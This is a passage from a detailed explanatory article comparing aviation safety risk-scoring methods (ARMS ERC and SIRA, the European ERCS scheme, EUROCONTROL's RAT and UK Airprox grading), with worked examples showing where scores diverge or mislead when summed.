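The ratings add up to 9.5 collisions, almost twice the true number, because the sum counts TCAS failure twice, once as a risk in the encounters where it worked and once as a fact in those where it didn't. For a single barrier with a chance of failure *p*, the total is too high by a factor of 2 − *p*, which is always below two. This error arises only when somebody adds the ratings up, so it doesn't affect an analyst who is sorting single reports, but it would matter to anyone who treated the total as a forecast of accidents.

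### Hard cases

**A single, very reliable barrier** could be graded "effective" or "limited". Suppose it fails once in 10,000 times. Three weaker barriers that each fail once in 10 times would, if independent, all fail together once in 1,000 times. By that arithmetic the single barrier is better and deserves "effective". The guidance says that the "effective" column *typically* involves several good barriers, which leaves room for one. The argument for "limited" is that people seldom know such a low failure rate with confidence, and if the estimate is wrong, there is no second barrier to make up for it. In the catastrophic row the choice is between 50 and 102, a small enough difference that an analyst needn't spend long on it.

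Several weak barriers can protect less than one strong barrier, even though a report that lists three safeguards may look reassuring. Three barriers that each fail half the time will all fail once in 8 times, which is worse than one barrier that fails once in 10 times. Multiplying failure rates this way also assumes that the barriers fail independently. In the example of the cross-connected controls, Nisula estimates that the mechanics' check and the pilots' check each miss the error once in 100 times, which would let it through once in 10,000 times. But Nisula also observes that both checks may fail for the same reasons, such as somebody confirming that a control surface moves without noticing which way. Barriers that share a weakness fail together more often than the calculation suggests.

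When a barrier worked this time but often fails, the analyst should grade it on its usual record. In the hangar example, an inspector found that a mechanic had signed for a task without doing it. If inspections of that kind catch only 3 in 10 unfinished tasks, the inspection was a weak barrier even though it worked this time. With little else behind it, the event belongs in the "minimal" column. An airline may not know the usual record, because the tasks that an inspection misses don't generate reports. Someone has to look for them, perhaps by repeating a sample of inspections.

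**A barrier that nobody can confirm was working.** ERC has no column for "unknown", although analysts who have to rate a report within a day or two will often meet barriers they can't confirm. The European scheme has a label for barriers that the analyst assumes remained. Treating every unconfirmed barrier as failed would fill the last column with routine events, while assuming they all worked would hide some of the serious ones. If the airline checks the equipment regularly and usually finds it in order, its normal reliability seems a fair starting point for the rating.

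A more careful analyst can rate the event both ways and see whether the column changes. For the lavatory cigarette, one doubtful extinguisher may make no difference if the container and the detector were sound. For the microlight, a working transponder could make a large difference, because TCAS would have backed up the pilot's sighting. The event would then look more like the one in crowded airspace, at 502. Without a transponder, it stays at 2500. A call to the microlight's owner might settle whether it had a working one, and would be worth making before anyone enters the number.

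## Reading the matrix: number, colour, action and totals

In the ERC matrix, the answer to question 1 gives the row and the answer to question 2 gives the column.

| Imagined accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

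The bottom row is a single cell, so the matrix has 13 cells. Each cell has a colour and a number called the risk index. The *Guide classification du risque des comptes-rendus d'événements de sécurité* (2022) from DSAC, the French civil aviation safety authority, treats these as separate results. The colour indicates the type of action to consider, and the number is the event's score.

### What each colour calls for

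| Colour | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Investigate immediately and take action | The near-overrun with weak brakes, 500 |
| Yellow | Investigate, or assess the risk further | The fuel spill under the A310, 21 |
| Green | Keep in the database and use for continuous improvement | A diversion that could not have led to an accident, 1 |

The colours are bands of the index, so 502 and 2500 are red as well. Two airlines may give the same index different colours because ICAO lets each organisation adapt the bands. An analyst should therefore check the colours on the airline's own matrix before deciding what action an index of 50 or 100 requires.

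The actions are adaptable too, and the sources differ slightly on how to respond to a red event. Nisula calls for immediate investigation and action. Chakib adds that an airline can treat a red event as a safety issue, the ARMS term for a continuing problem with stated limits. That seems to blur the distinction between an event and an issue, but Nisula also accepts that one potentially severe event sometimes reveals an issue, though it usually takes several similar events.

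An event's colour can change after the initial classification. Organisations covered by the EU's reporting rules must send the authority an initial risk classification within 72 hours of learning about an event, by whatever method they choose. DSAC expects them to revise it as the analysis progresses. A final analysis is due within three months if the event carried a potential risk. For example, an airline that learns in the second week that the microlight had no transponder can still correct the index.

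DSAC also tells organisations to base their corrective actions on the classification, but not on it alone. This matters most for green events, such as the mechanic's early signature if the analyst put it in the bottom row.

### Where the numbers come from

The group started with insurance data on accidents. According to Nisula, losses across the accident categories were in a ratio of roughly 1:5:25. The last column follows that ratio exactly, with 100 for a minor accident, 500 for a major one and 2500 for a catastrophe. The group also wanted roughly exponential scales in both directions and a ratio of at least about 1000 between the highest and lowest values.

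The columns have a weaker basis than the rows. According to the ARMS manual, the group used the same ratio for the barrier axis "for symmetry". No data showed that minimal barriers let through five times as many accidents as limited ones. Nisula describes the derivation as "semi-scientific", which seems fair if "scientific" refers to the rows.

An earlier version of the matrix appears in Nisula (2008), in *Operational Risk Management*, a presentation from that December:

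| Imagined accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2500 |
| Major | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this draft, three different cells have the value 100, two have 500 and two have 20. By June 2009 the group had given every cell a unique value by adding one or two points to some of them, which produced 21, 101, 102 and 502. A 101 in the database now shows that the analyst imagined a major accident with minimal barriers left. The extra points only identify the cell, so an event at 102 is not riskier than one at 101.

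The same 2008 presentation contains another, apparently older, set of numbers in its diagrams of the overall process. The top row is 30, 100, 300 and 1000, the next is 10, 30, 100 and 300, and the third is 3, 10, 30 and 100. Adjacent values differ by a factor of about three. These values still appear in a diagram in Nisula's 2010 guide, so a reader of the ARMS slides can easily copy the wrong matrix.

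### Testing the diagonals

The steps in the final matrix vary in size. Above the bottom row, going up a row multiplies the index by about five. So does going right from "limited" to "minimal", or from "minimal" to "not effective". Going from "effective" to "limited" only about doubles it, from 50 to 102, 10 to 21, and 2 to 4.

This casts doubt on a claim in the ARMS manual that more barriers offset a harsher accident outcome. If the claim were true, an analyst could imagine a worse accident, count the additional barriers that would have to fail first, and get nearly the same index. On the matrix, the analyst would move one row up and one column left.

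| Starting cell | One row up, one column left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (minor, minimal) | 21 (major, limited) | 1.05 |
| 100 (minor, not effective) | 101 (major, minimal) | 1.01 |
| 101 (major, minimal) | 102 (catastrophic, limited) | 1.01 |
| 500 (major, not effective) | 502 (catastrophic, minimal) | 1.00 |
| 4 (minor, limited) | 10 (major, effective) | 2.5 |
| 21 (major, limited) | 50 (catastrophic, effective) | 2.4 |

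The claim holds for four of the six moves and fails for the two that end in the left-hand column. For example, Nisula placed the fuel spill at major and limited, for an index of 21. Another analyst might picture a fire that kills a dozen passengers, judge the barriers effective because so many things would have to go wrong first, and enter 50. The second index is more than twice the first, even though the two analysts may agree about the danger.

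The small step probably has a practical reason. With a factor of five throughout, the left-hand column would contain about 20, 4 and 0.8 instead of 50, 10 and 2. The bottom row is fixed at 1, so an event that could have caused a minor injury would then score less than one that could not have hurt anybody. The older values, with steps of about three, avoided this problem and passed the test on every diagonal, so the claim was true of that matrix. It became false at the left edge when the group adopted the ratio from the insurance data.

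The factor of 2.5 by which the left edge fails matters little for sorting reports, because any matrix of this kind is coarse. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that when both axes are logarithmic, lines of constant risk run diagonally, and that with steps of ten the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within a single cell. By the same arithmetic, steps of five allow a factor of 25, well above 2.5. The failure is more of a concern when someone adds up thousands of events, since most reports with any accident potential probably belong in the left-hand column.

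### Adding up the indices

An airline can add up event-based ratings, and the total for a group of *n* events is

*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

where each *r* is the index of one event. Nisula suggests totals by airport, by phase of flight or by time of year, and illustrates the idea with five fictitious airports, AAA to EEE. The events are unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft close to landing is still too fast, too high or not yet set up properly. AAA has the most events. EEE has the highest rate per landing. DDD has neither, but it has the highest total index.

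Nisula's explanation is that the ground around DDD may be so hazardous that an overrun would kill nearly everyone on board. As an invented example, suppose the remaining barriers were "limited" in every case, and an overrun would be a major accident at AAA and EEE but a catastrophe at DDD.

| Airport | Landings | Events | Events per 1,000 landings | Index of each event | Total index | Total per landing |
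|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 6,000 | 36 | 6 | 21 | 756 | 0.13 |
| DDD | 3,000 | 15 | 5 | 102 | 1,530 | 0.51 |
| EEE | 800 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 252 | 0.32 |

A manager who looked only at the number of events would send help to AAA, and one who looked at the rate would send it to EEE. DDD has the lowest event rate, but its total risk index is twice that of AAA. The last column shows the risk index per landing because the total grows with traffic. EEE has a third of AAA's total but more than twice its risk index per landing, so a pilot about to fly to one of the two should worry more about EEE.

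Totals can also use far more data than analysts could rate by hand. Nisula describes a project that semi-automatically assigned ERC values to losses of separation (aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow) around London. It combined controllers' reports with automatic conflict warnings and other alerts to map accumulated risk by airspace sector.

### When green outweighs red

Suppose an airline has one near-overrun this year, with an index of 500, in which the aircraft stopped on the runway by luck. The airline also receives 600 reports of delays, diversions and sick passengers, none of which could have led to an accident. Each scores 1, so together they score 600. Adding up the scores therefore makes these reports look like a greater risk than the near-overrun.

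The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is absurd because an event that could not have become an accident carried no accident risk. Such an event should add nothing to the total, but the lowest index is 1. Nisula suggests that airlines check the scale by asking how many of their least severe events would add up to the risk of one fatal accident avoided by pure luck. The matrix implies 2,500. If the least severe events are those in the bottom row, no number of them should be enough. The simplest remedy is to leave that row out of totals.

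Leaving it out doesn't solve the whole problem, because the scale also gives too much weight to events with good barriers. In the top row, the last column scores 50 times as much as the first. If an event saved only by luck had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, then the cigarette in the lavatory, which scored 50, would have had a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the aircraft, which is surely far too high. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 times would all fail together once in a million times, and an index proportional to that risk would be 0.25.

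None of this harms the sorting of reports, since the cigarette still ranks below the near-collision. But when scores are added up, fifty cigarette reports equal one report of a microlight nearly hitting an airliner. The more often well-protected events happen, the more they distort the total. An AI system that blocks thousands of outputs a day would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

Uneven reporting also distorts the total. If a campaign persuades cabin crew to report every cigarette end, and reports rise from 20 a year to 40, the total goes up by 1,000. The flights are no more dangerous, and the airline probably knows more about its cabins. But a manager whose bonus depends on a falling total would have a reason to oppose the campaign. Flight data monitoring is less affected, because the recorder captures an unstabilised approach whether or not the pilots report it.

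Rare events with a high index also make totals vary widely. A small airline might have quarterly totals of 900, 1,000 and 950, and then 3,450 because of one event with an index of 2500. The last quarter was worse, but a single event is poor evidence of a trend. If the analyst had chosen "minimal" instead of "not effective" for that event, the total would have been 1,452.

The sources differ on how widely to sum the index values. Nisula's 2009 presentation recommends the index for summing the risks of *similar* events. By 2010 Nisula was also proposing indicators of an airline's total operational risk, and ICAO considers the sums useful for judging a whole organisation's safety performance. Summing similar events is much easier to defend. Most of the errors described above cancel out when comparing unstabilised approaches at two airports, if the same flight data software found them and the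 same people rated them. A single figure for the whole airline combines events as different as cigarette incidents and near-collisions, and a shift in the mix of reports can raise or lower it.

Chakib calls the sum of all event risks the "historic" amount of risk taken, and calls the index a relative value. The total describes flights that have already landed. It can be used for comparisons such as "the approaches to DDD carried about twice as much risk as those to AAA last year", provided that the reporting was comparable. A total of 1,530 is not a number of deaths, an amount of money or a probability, and no regulator has a threshold to compare it with. It couldn't be used to forecast accidents even if double counting of failed barriers didn't inflate it. A safety office that publishes a total would do well to print the number of red, yellow and green events beside it.

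### After a yellow or red result

After the near-overrun, investigators would want to know how the maintenance error happened and whether other aircraft have the same fault. If other aircraft might have it, the airline has a continuing problem, which it can assess with SIRA.

The analyst begins by defining the limits of the problem. For the weak brakes, Nisula defines the issue as the risk of a runway overrun because of poor braking caused by one particular maintenance error. The definition covers three named aircraft types at any airport in the current network, including the usual alternates, during the winter of 2008–2009. It provides written answers to all the questions about "similar" events that arose with the ordinary risk matrix.

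SIRA then uses four factors:

1. The frequency of the triggering event, *f*, which here is the maintenance error.
2. The chance that the avoidance barriers fail, *p*ₐ, so that the aircraft reaches an undesirable operational state, such as landing without enough braking.
3. The chance that the recovery barriers then fail as well, *p*ᵣ.
4. The severity of the accident, in the same four classes as in ERC.

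Nisula describes risk as the product of the four factors. In the ARMS spreadsheet, however, only the first three are multiplied:

accident frequency = *f* × *p*ₐ × *p*ᵣ

The severity then determines the highest tolerable frequency. Nisula gives the limits as 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic accident, 10⁻⁷ for a major one and 10⁻⁵ for a minor one. ARMS took these limits from the European and American certification rules for aircraft design and chose to apply them to airline operations.

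A sample sheet in the 2010 guide has figures that would suit the weak brakes. The trigger occurs about once in 100,000 sectors (a sector is one flight from take-off to landing), and each set of barriers fails once in 10 times. The accident frequency is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷ per sector.

This frequency is exactly at the limit for a major accident, and the spreadsheet returns "Secure". In the 2008 version, that was the middle of five classes: "Stop", "Improve", "Secure", "Monitor" and "Accept". If an overrun would be catastrophic, as at DDD, the same frequency would be 100 times too high.

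The airline can also use the formula to estimate the effect of a new barrier, something Nisula had found no guidance on in the older methods. Suppose the airline adds a brake test before the aircraft returns to service, and the test misses the fault one time in 10. The accident frequency falls to 10⁻⁸, provided the test doesn't fail for the same reasons as the existing checks. That condition may not hold for the crossed flight controls.

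SIRA needs numbers that an airline may not have. Nisula suggests taking them from the event database or estimating them, and the classes are a factor of ten apart so that a rough estimate is enough. Even a rough estimate is impossible for some changes, such as reorganising management or contracting out maintenance, because nobody can say how often the trigger will occur or which barriers will weaken. In those cases, Nisula recommends a qualitative judgement, made through a defined process and typically by a group.

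## Scoring the same event under the European scheme

An airline in the European Union may rate its own events with ERC, but the national authority that receives its reports must score them with the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), which sets out the scheme, has applied since January 2021, and national authorities and EASA have had to use the scheme since January 2023. DSAC lists ARMS as the common choice for French airlines and maintenance organisations, and ERCS as an advanced option for flying schools. Many events therefore get two ratings, one from the airline and one from the authority.

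Chakib says ERCS follows the core principles of ERC. ERCS keeps ERC's two questions, but analysts answer them with lookup tables and a sum instead of a few broad judgements.

### From the type of accident to a letter

The analyst first picks a key risk area, the most likely type of accident the event could have become. The ten areas are airborne collision, aircraft upset (loss of control), collision on the runway, excursion from the runway, fire or pressurisation, ground damage, collision with an obstacle in flight, collision with terrain, other injuries, and security.

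Next comes the potential loss of life, which depends mainly on the size of the aircraft. The two answers together give a severity letter.

| Letter | Accident | Possible deaths | Value if the accident happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Extreme catastrophe | More than 100 | 1,000,000 |
| S | Significant accident | 20 to 100 | 500,000 |
| M | Major accident, or destruction of the aircraft | 2 to 19 | 100,000 |
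| I | One death, a life-changing injury or substantial damage | 1 | 10,000 |
| E | Other injuries or minor damage | 0 | 1,000 |
| A | No likelihood of an accident | None | 0 |

An excursion can't score X, however large the aircraft, and an airborne collision or a fire can't score E. These limits remove some of the choices that make ERC ratings differ. Under ERC, for example, the analyst of the kite on approach had to choose between light damage and the loss of the aircraft. The European definition of an obstacle includes tethered objects, so a kite on a string belongs under obstacle collision, where the lowest letter is I. If the aircraft was an airliner with more than 100 seats, the letter is X.

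The European Commission counts "potential passengers", so an almost empty airliner presumably gets the same letter as a full one. A cargo aircraft of equivalent size also counts as more than 100 possible deaths, even with only two pilots on board, and so does any type of aircraft in a heavily populated area. ERCS differs in this from event-based risk, in which the analyst counts the passengers actually on board. Counting potential passengers makes scores more consistent, because an authority can look up an aircraft's size more easily than the number of people on a particular flight.

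### Eight barriers and a sum

ERCS uses the same eight weighted barriers, in the same order, for every kind of event. The last two columns of this table show the best possible score for an airborne collision involving a large airliner, depending on which barrier stopped it.

| No. | Barrier | Weight | Highest possible sum | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 | 17 | X9, green |
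| 2 | Tactical planning before the flight | 2 | 12 | X6, green |
| 3 | Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | 10 | X5, green |
| 4 | Situational awareness and action | 2 | 7 | X4, yellow |
| 5 | Warning systems, and people's response to them | 3 | 5 | X3, yellow |
| 6 | Late recovery | 1 | 2 | X1, red |
| 7 | Protections, including providence | 1 | 1 | X1, red |
| 8 | Low-energy occurrence | 1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

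The eighth barrier applies only to ground damage, excursions and injuries.

The analyst identifies the stopping barrier, then gives every barrier one of six labels:

- **Stopped:** the barrier prevented the accident.
- **Remaining known:** the analyst knows that the barrier was still in place behind the stopping barrier.
- **Remaining assumed:** the analyst assumes that it was.
- **Failed known:** the analyst knows that the barrier failed.
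- **Failed assumed:** the analyst assumes that it failed, even with little or no information.
- **Not applicable:** the barrier has no bearing on the event.

The first three labels give a barrier its full weight, and the other three give it none. An assumed state therefore counts the same as a known one, and the final score doesn't show which it was. The regulation also has no rule for choosing between "remaining assumed" and "failed assumed" when the report gives no evidence either way.

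Barriers listed before the stopping barrier get no credit. If an event got as far as a cockpit warning, planning, procedures and the crew's awareness did not stop it, so the analyst can't label them "stopped" or "remaining". This rule sets the limits in the table. A near-collision stopped by a warning can't be green if a large airliner was involved, and one stopped by late recovery is always red.

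To get the barrier score, the analyst adds up the weights, halves the sum and rounds up. A sum of 5 gives a score of 3, and the maximum of 18 gives 9. A score of 0 means no barrier was left and the accident happened. The letter and the barrier score together make a code such as X3. Each code has a numerical value, which falls by a factor of ten for every step up in the barrier score. The value is 1,000,000 for X0, 1,000 for X3 and 0.001 for X9.

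| Colour | Codes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Red | X0–X2, S0–S2, M0–M1, I0 | 5,000 and above |
| Yellow | X3–X4, S3–S4, M2–M3, I1–I2, E0–E1 | 50 to 1,000 |
| Green | X5–X9, S5–S9, M4–M9, I3–I9, E2–E9 | 10 and below |

### The two near-collisions again

For the TCAS alert in crowded uncontrolled airspace, assume that at least one of the aircraft had more than 100 seats. The key risk area is airborne collision and the letter is X. TCAS and the crews' response stopped the event, which earns 3 points for barrier 5. Nobody knows whether the crews could have avoided each other at the last second, or whether luck would have kept them apart. If the analyst labels both later barriers "remaining assumed", each adds 1 point:

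3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which gives a barrier score of 3.

The code is X3, which is yellow and has a value of 1,000. If either of the later barriers had failed, the sum would be 4 and the code would be X2, which is red and has a value of 10,000. If both had failed, the sum would be 3 and the code would still be X2. Under ERC, the same event is red, with a value of 502.

The colour therefore depends on two points that the analyst only assumed, one of which is credit for luck that the crews never needed. In Chakib's list of suggested actions, a red event calls for immediate investigation and a yellow one is an "investigation candidate", so two authorities could agree on everything in the report and still respond differently.

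The classification of TCAS matters even more. TCAS fits much better under "warning systems", but Nisula counts it as a recovery barrier, so an analyst who had learned ARMS might put it under "late recovery", which scores 1 point. Adding 1 point for providence gives a sum of 2 and the code X1. The value would then be 100,000, which is 100 times the value under "warning systems".

The assumption about seats also matters, because many aircraft in uncontrolled airspace are small. If both aircraft had four seats, the letter would be M, and the same barriers would give M3, which is yellow with a value of 100.

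The score for the microlight near the landing path assumes the other aircraft was an airliner with more than 100 seats. Under ARMS, the sighting counted as luck. In ERCS, luck is the "providence" in barrier 7, so the sum is 1 and the code is X1, which is red and has a value of 100,000.

An analyst who credited the pilot with a last-second avoidance would choose late recovery as the stopping barrier. Adding the remaining barrier, providence, would give a sum of 2, which is also X1. Under ERC, the same disagreement made the difference between an index of 502 and one of 2500. Only a more generous reading changes the European code. If the pilot's lookout counts as situational awareness, the event earns 2 points for situational awareness and 1 each for late recovery and providence. Assuming the microlight had no transponder and TCAS gave no warning, the total is 4 and the code is X2, still red.

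### What the different design changes

ERC puts an accident and a lucky escape in the same column, but ERCS gives 0 only to an actual accident and 1 to an event that luck alone stopped. If the values are proportional to risk, an event that luck alone stopped had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in the accident. Separating the two is useful to an authority because its database contains both accidents and near misses.

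ERCS also has a much wider range than ERC. Along the top row, ERC spans a factor of 50. ERCS goes from 0.001 to 1,000,000, a factor of a billion, or a hundred million if actual accidents are left out. Each point of weight reduces the risk by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. A warning system with a weight of 3 therefore reduces the risk about 32-fold, and sound design with a weight of 5 about 316-fold. Adding weights is equivalent to multiplying the barriers' chances of failure, which is valid only if the barriers fail independently. The regulation gives no data to support the weights or the tenfold steps.

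The wide range corrects two faults in ERC totals. Events that could not have led to an accident score A and are worth 0, so 600 reports of delays and sick passengers no longer outweigh a near-overrun. Well-protected events also count for very little. If the fire-resistant container stopped the cigarette fire on a large airliner, and the crew, the detector, the extinguisher and providence remained, the sum is 5 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 12, which gives a code of X6 and a value of 1. It would take 100,000 such fires to equal the microlight event, compared with 50 under ERC.

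ERCS values are also consistent along the diagonals, which ERC values were not at the left edge. X3, M2, I1 and E0 are all worth 1,000. The only exception is the S row, which has half the value of the X row.

But the wide range of scores lets small judgements change the total substantially. Suppose an authority scores 100 TCAS encounters as X3, for a total of 100,000. If a colleague assumes that one later barrier failed in 10 of them, the total rises to 190,000. A country whose analysts always chose "failed assumed" would appear to have ten times as much collision risk as a neighbour with identical traffic.

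The fixed order of the barriers can also produce odd results. If a cabin crew member smells the cigarette before anything catches fire, the stopping barrier is situational awareness, number 4. The container is part of the aircraft's design, number 1, so it isn't counted, although it could still have contained a fire if the crew had noticed nothing. The sum is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the code is X4, with a value of 100. The event is therefore rated a hundred times as risky, even though the crew found the cigarette earlier. An analyst could avoid some of this by moving the container to "protections", but that barrier is worth only 1 point, which is already counted for providence.

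DSAC warns that the eight high-level barriers require a detailed assessment of each organisation's own barriers, which the method doesn't explain. For the hydraulic failure, the code depends on which barrier the analyst credits with stopping the event. If the analyst decides that the aircraft's other hydraulic systems stopped it, design earns 5 points and the code can be X9. If the analyst decides that design failed and the crew's procedures stopped it, the best code is X5, which has a value 10,000 times as high. Both codes are green, so the choice hardly affects what happens next, but it does affect any total of these values.

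Severity also still depends on judgement, because analysts may disagree about the worst likely accident. For the near-overrun with 110 passengers, the worst likely excursion would be rated S. Luck prevented it, so the code is S1, which is red and worth 50,000. An analyst who kept Nisula's slow overrun as the worst likely accident, with injuries but none fatal or life-changing, would enter E1, which is yellow and worth 100. The choice of accident changes the value by a factor of 500, compared with five under ERC.

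### Converting an ERC rating

When an airline sends an ERC rating, the authority can score the event again from the beginning or convert the rating. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) provides a direct conversion, which authorities have to use if they convert a rating from the standard four-by-four ERC matrix. It has two parts:

1. **Severity.** The authority takes the type of occurrence and the aircraft's mass group from the report. If the type corresponds directly to a key risk area, the two together give the severity letter.
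2. **Barriers.** The authority takes the ERC answer on barrier effectiveness, from "effective" to "not effective", and reads off the corresponding ERCS column.

The conversion thus ignores the ERC row. The airline may already have chosen between a major and a catastrophic accident, but the authority works out the severity again from the type of event and the size of the aircraft. This makes sense because the two methods define the accident differently, but it means that an airline's barrier rating for a mild accident can be paired with a letter for a much worse one. For the near-overrun, "not effective" referred to a slow overrun with injuries, but the letter would describe whatever accident the authority's tables give for an aircraft of that size.

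An authority that receives only the number 502 can still tell that the barriers were "minimal". But four ERC columns can't supply the detail of ten ERCS scores. The converted score also doesn't show which barriers remained or which of them the analyst had assumed.

Direct conversion isn't possible if the report lacks the type of occurrence or the mass group, or if the airline has adapted the matrix. The authority has to work out the missing part with the ordinary ERCS procedure or another that gives an equivalent result. DSAC asks organisations that use ERCS themselves to enter the code, the accident and the assessment of each barrier. Its model entry is an X3 for a collision in flight. The barrier assessments let a reader see how much of the code is based on assumption.

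### How EASA uses the scores

EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) adds up the numerical values to rank the key risk areas in each part of aviation. For air traffic management, it covers 9,533 scored occurrences from 2023 and 2024. Airborne collision had the highest total risk, with 3,786 occurrences, followed by collision on the runway, with 903. Terrain collision came third with only 289 occurrences, ahead of ground damage, aircraft upset and other injuries, even though all three were more frequent. EASA says the ranking describes the risks during those two years and does not predict future ones.

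EASA also illustrates why it wants a risk score in addition to the official classes of "accident" and "serious incident". A collision between a ground vehicle and an aircraft that causes substantial damage is an accident, while a near miss between two airliners is only a serious incident. In ERCS, the near miss scores 100,000 if only luck prevented a collision. The vehicle accident scores 1,000 if the analyst follows the severity table, which gives E when nobody could have died, or 10,000 if the analyst follows the description of the letter I, which includes substantial damage.

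The data are still incomplete. Of about 690,000 records from 2023 and 2024, 46% had a score, 41% had none and 13% were marked "pending". One member state had 83,512 of the 87,391 pending records. Ranking events by key risk area requires records with both a score and a key risk area, and only 28% had both. If authorities are more likely to score some kinds of event than others, the rankings will be distorted.

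Some of the scores are also questionable. About one in five of the scored accidents and serious incidents was green, which EASA does not expect. Authorities also gave yellow codes to many occurrences "without safety effect", including 1,360 at X4. Some of the green accidents may be mistakes, but the method itself can also give an accident a green score. If turbulence breaks a passenger's leg, an analyst who scores the injury enters E0 (yellow) because the injury happened. An analyst who considers loss of control the worst likely accident, with most barriers still in place, may enter X5 (green).

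A few serious events also dominate the totals in EASA's review. The most common code was X9, with nearly 55,000 records that together score about 55, less than a single X4. The 4,790 X3 records total 4.79 million, about the same as 48 X1 events. Errors in the few red scores therefore affect the totals far more than errors in the tens of thousands of green ones.

EASA called the method "still quite new" in 2025 and planned to add a year of scores with each edition until the rankings covered five years. EASA's *ASR 2026* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, covers safety in 2025, so its rankings would draw on three years of scores under that plan. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* also links each safety issue to the "worst likely" key risk areas it contributes to. EASA has added ERCS to its inspections of national authorities, which gives them a further reason to complete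 their records.

The 2021 regulation required every member state to report to the European Commission and EASA on its use of the scheme by 31 March 2026, and every five years after that. EASA has to review those reports and regularly check that the conversion from ERC still works. SKYbrary's *Regulation 2021/2082 Arrangements for Implementation of ERCS* (2022) lists only one correction, to a figure number. A rule for choosing between "remaining assumed" and "failed assumed" would be more useful, since that choice alone can change a near-collision from yellow to red.

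## How near-collisions are graded, and what the grades missed before the 2025 Washington accident

Analysts can measure a near-collision by the distance between the two aircraft, but they have no comparable measurement for a cigarette end or a missing cockpit door. Distance is objective and radar often records it, but it is an incomplete guide to risk. Two aircraft that pass close together while both crews watch each other and a controller has a plan may be in less danger than two that pass much further apart without either crew knowing the other is there. The bodies that grade near-collisions differ in how they combine distance with barriers.

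### EUROCONTROL's points

The Risk Analysis Tool (RAT) comes from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports European air traffic management. EU rules prescribe it for losses of the required separation between aircraft and for runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly in a runway's protected area. EUROCONTROL's *RAT Guidance Material* (2020) describes the RAT as a tool for use after an investigation, so its score comes later than an ERC rating.

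Severity has two parts. "Risk of collision" covers the distance and the closing speed, and "controllability" covers how well controllers, pilots and warning systems managed the situation. Investigators also score how likely a similar event is to recur, but this doesn't affect the severity. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2014/035/R* (2014) sets out the points for a loss of separation in the air:

| Criterion | Best score | Worst score |
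|---|---|---|
| Separation, as a share of the required minimum | 0 | 10 |
| Rate of closure | 0 | 5 |
| Controller's detection of the conflict | 0 | 5 |
| Controller's plan | 0 | 5 |
| Execution of the plan, by controller and pilots | 0 | 15 |
| Automatic alert to the controller | 0 | 5 |
| Recovery once separation is lost | 0 | 25 |
| TCAS, or a pilot's sighting where TCAS does not apply | 0 | 10 |
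| Pilots' response to TCAS or to the sighting | 0 | 15 |

A total of 0 to 9 means no safety effect (E), 10 to 17 means a significant incident (C), and 18 to 30 means a major incident (B). A serious incident (A) needs a score "higher than 31", which leaves 31 without a class.

Suppose two aircraft should stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and they pass at 2.5 miles and 600 feet. They kept 50% of the horizontal minimum and 60% of the vertical minimum. The investigator scores separation using the better figure, 60%, which gives 3. The investigator scores closing speed using the worse figure, so if the aircraft were closing at 150 knots horizontally (medium) and 2,500 feet a minute vertically (high), the high rate gives 4. The two scores add up to 7 for risk of collision.

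The rest of the score depends on the barriers, so two events in which aircraft pass at the same distance can get different grades. If the controller noticed the conflict late, made an inadequate plan and carried it out badly, but then recovered well, that adds 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9, for a total of 16, a C. If the controller never noticed, the automatic alert failed and nobody did anything, that adds at least 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 30, for a total of at least 37, an A.

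The RAT scores both distance, with up to 15 points, and barriers, with up to 80. But the investigator adds points for barriers that failed, which an ERC analyst ignores. If TCAS resolves the conflict and both crews follow its instructions, the last two rows score 0, and no row covers what would have happened if TCAS had not issued an advisory.

A pilot's sighting of the other aircraft can earn the same zero scores as TCAS, which is generous for such a weak barrier. EUROCONTROL gives credit for the pilot's response only in "alerted" see-and-avoid, in which pilots already know about the other aircraft. A panel may also lower the closure score by one step if both pilots had each other in sight and could have acted.

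The RAT handles missing information better than ERC or the European scheme. Each criterion has a reliability weight, and the weights add up to 100. If an investigator can't score a criterion, they leave it blank and its weight doesn't count toward the total. If the total falls below 70, the event is graded D, "not determined". But a blank also adds no points to the severity score, so when the total stays at 70 or above, missing evidence can still make an event look milder than it was.

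### A hang-glider near Newquay

The UK Airprox Board grades each near-collision by risk. A means a serious risk of collision, B means safety was compromised, C means there was no risk of collision, D means there was too little information to judge the risk, and E means normal safety standards applied.

The UK Airprox Board judges whether each of its nine barriers was available ("provision") and how well people used it ("application"). Under its *2019 airprox barrier assessment guide*, see-and-avoid has full provision if at least one pilot sees the other aircraft early enough to act effectively. It has partial provision if the sighting comes too late for that, and none if neither pilot sees the other in time to make a material difference. Each barrier's weight stays the same from case to case.

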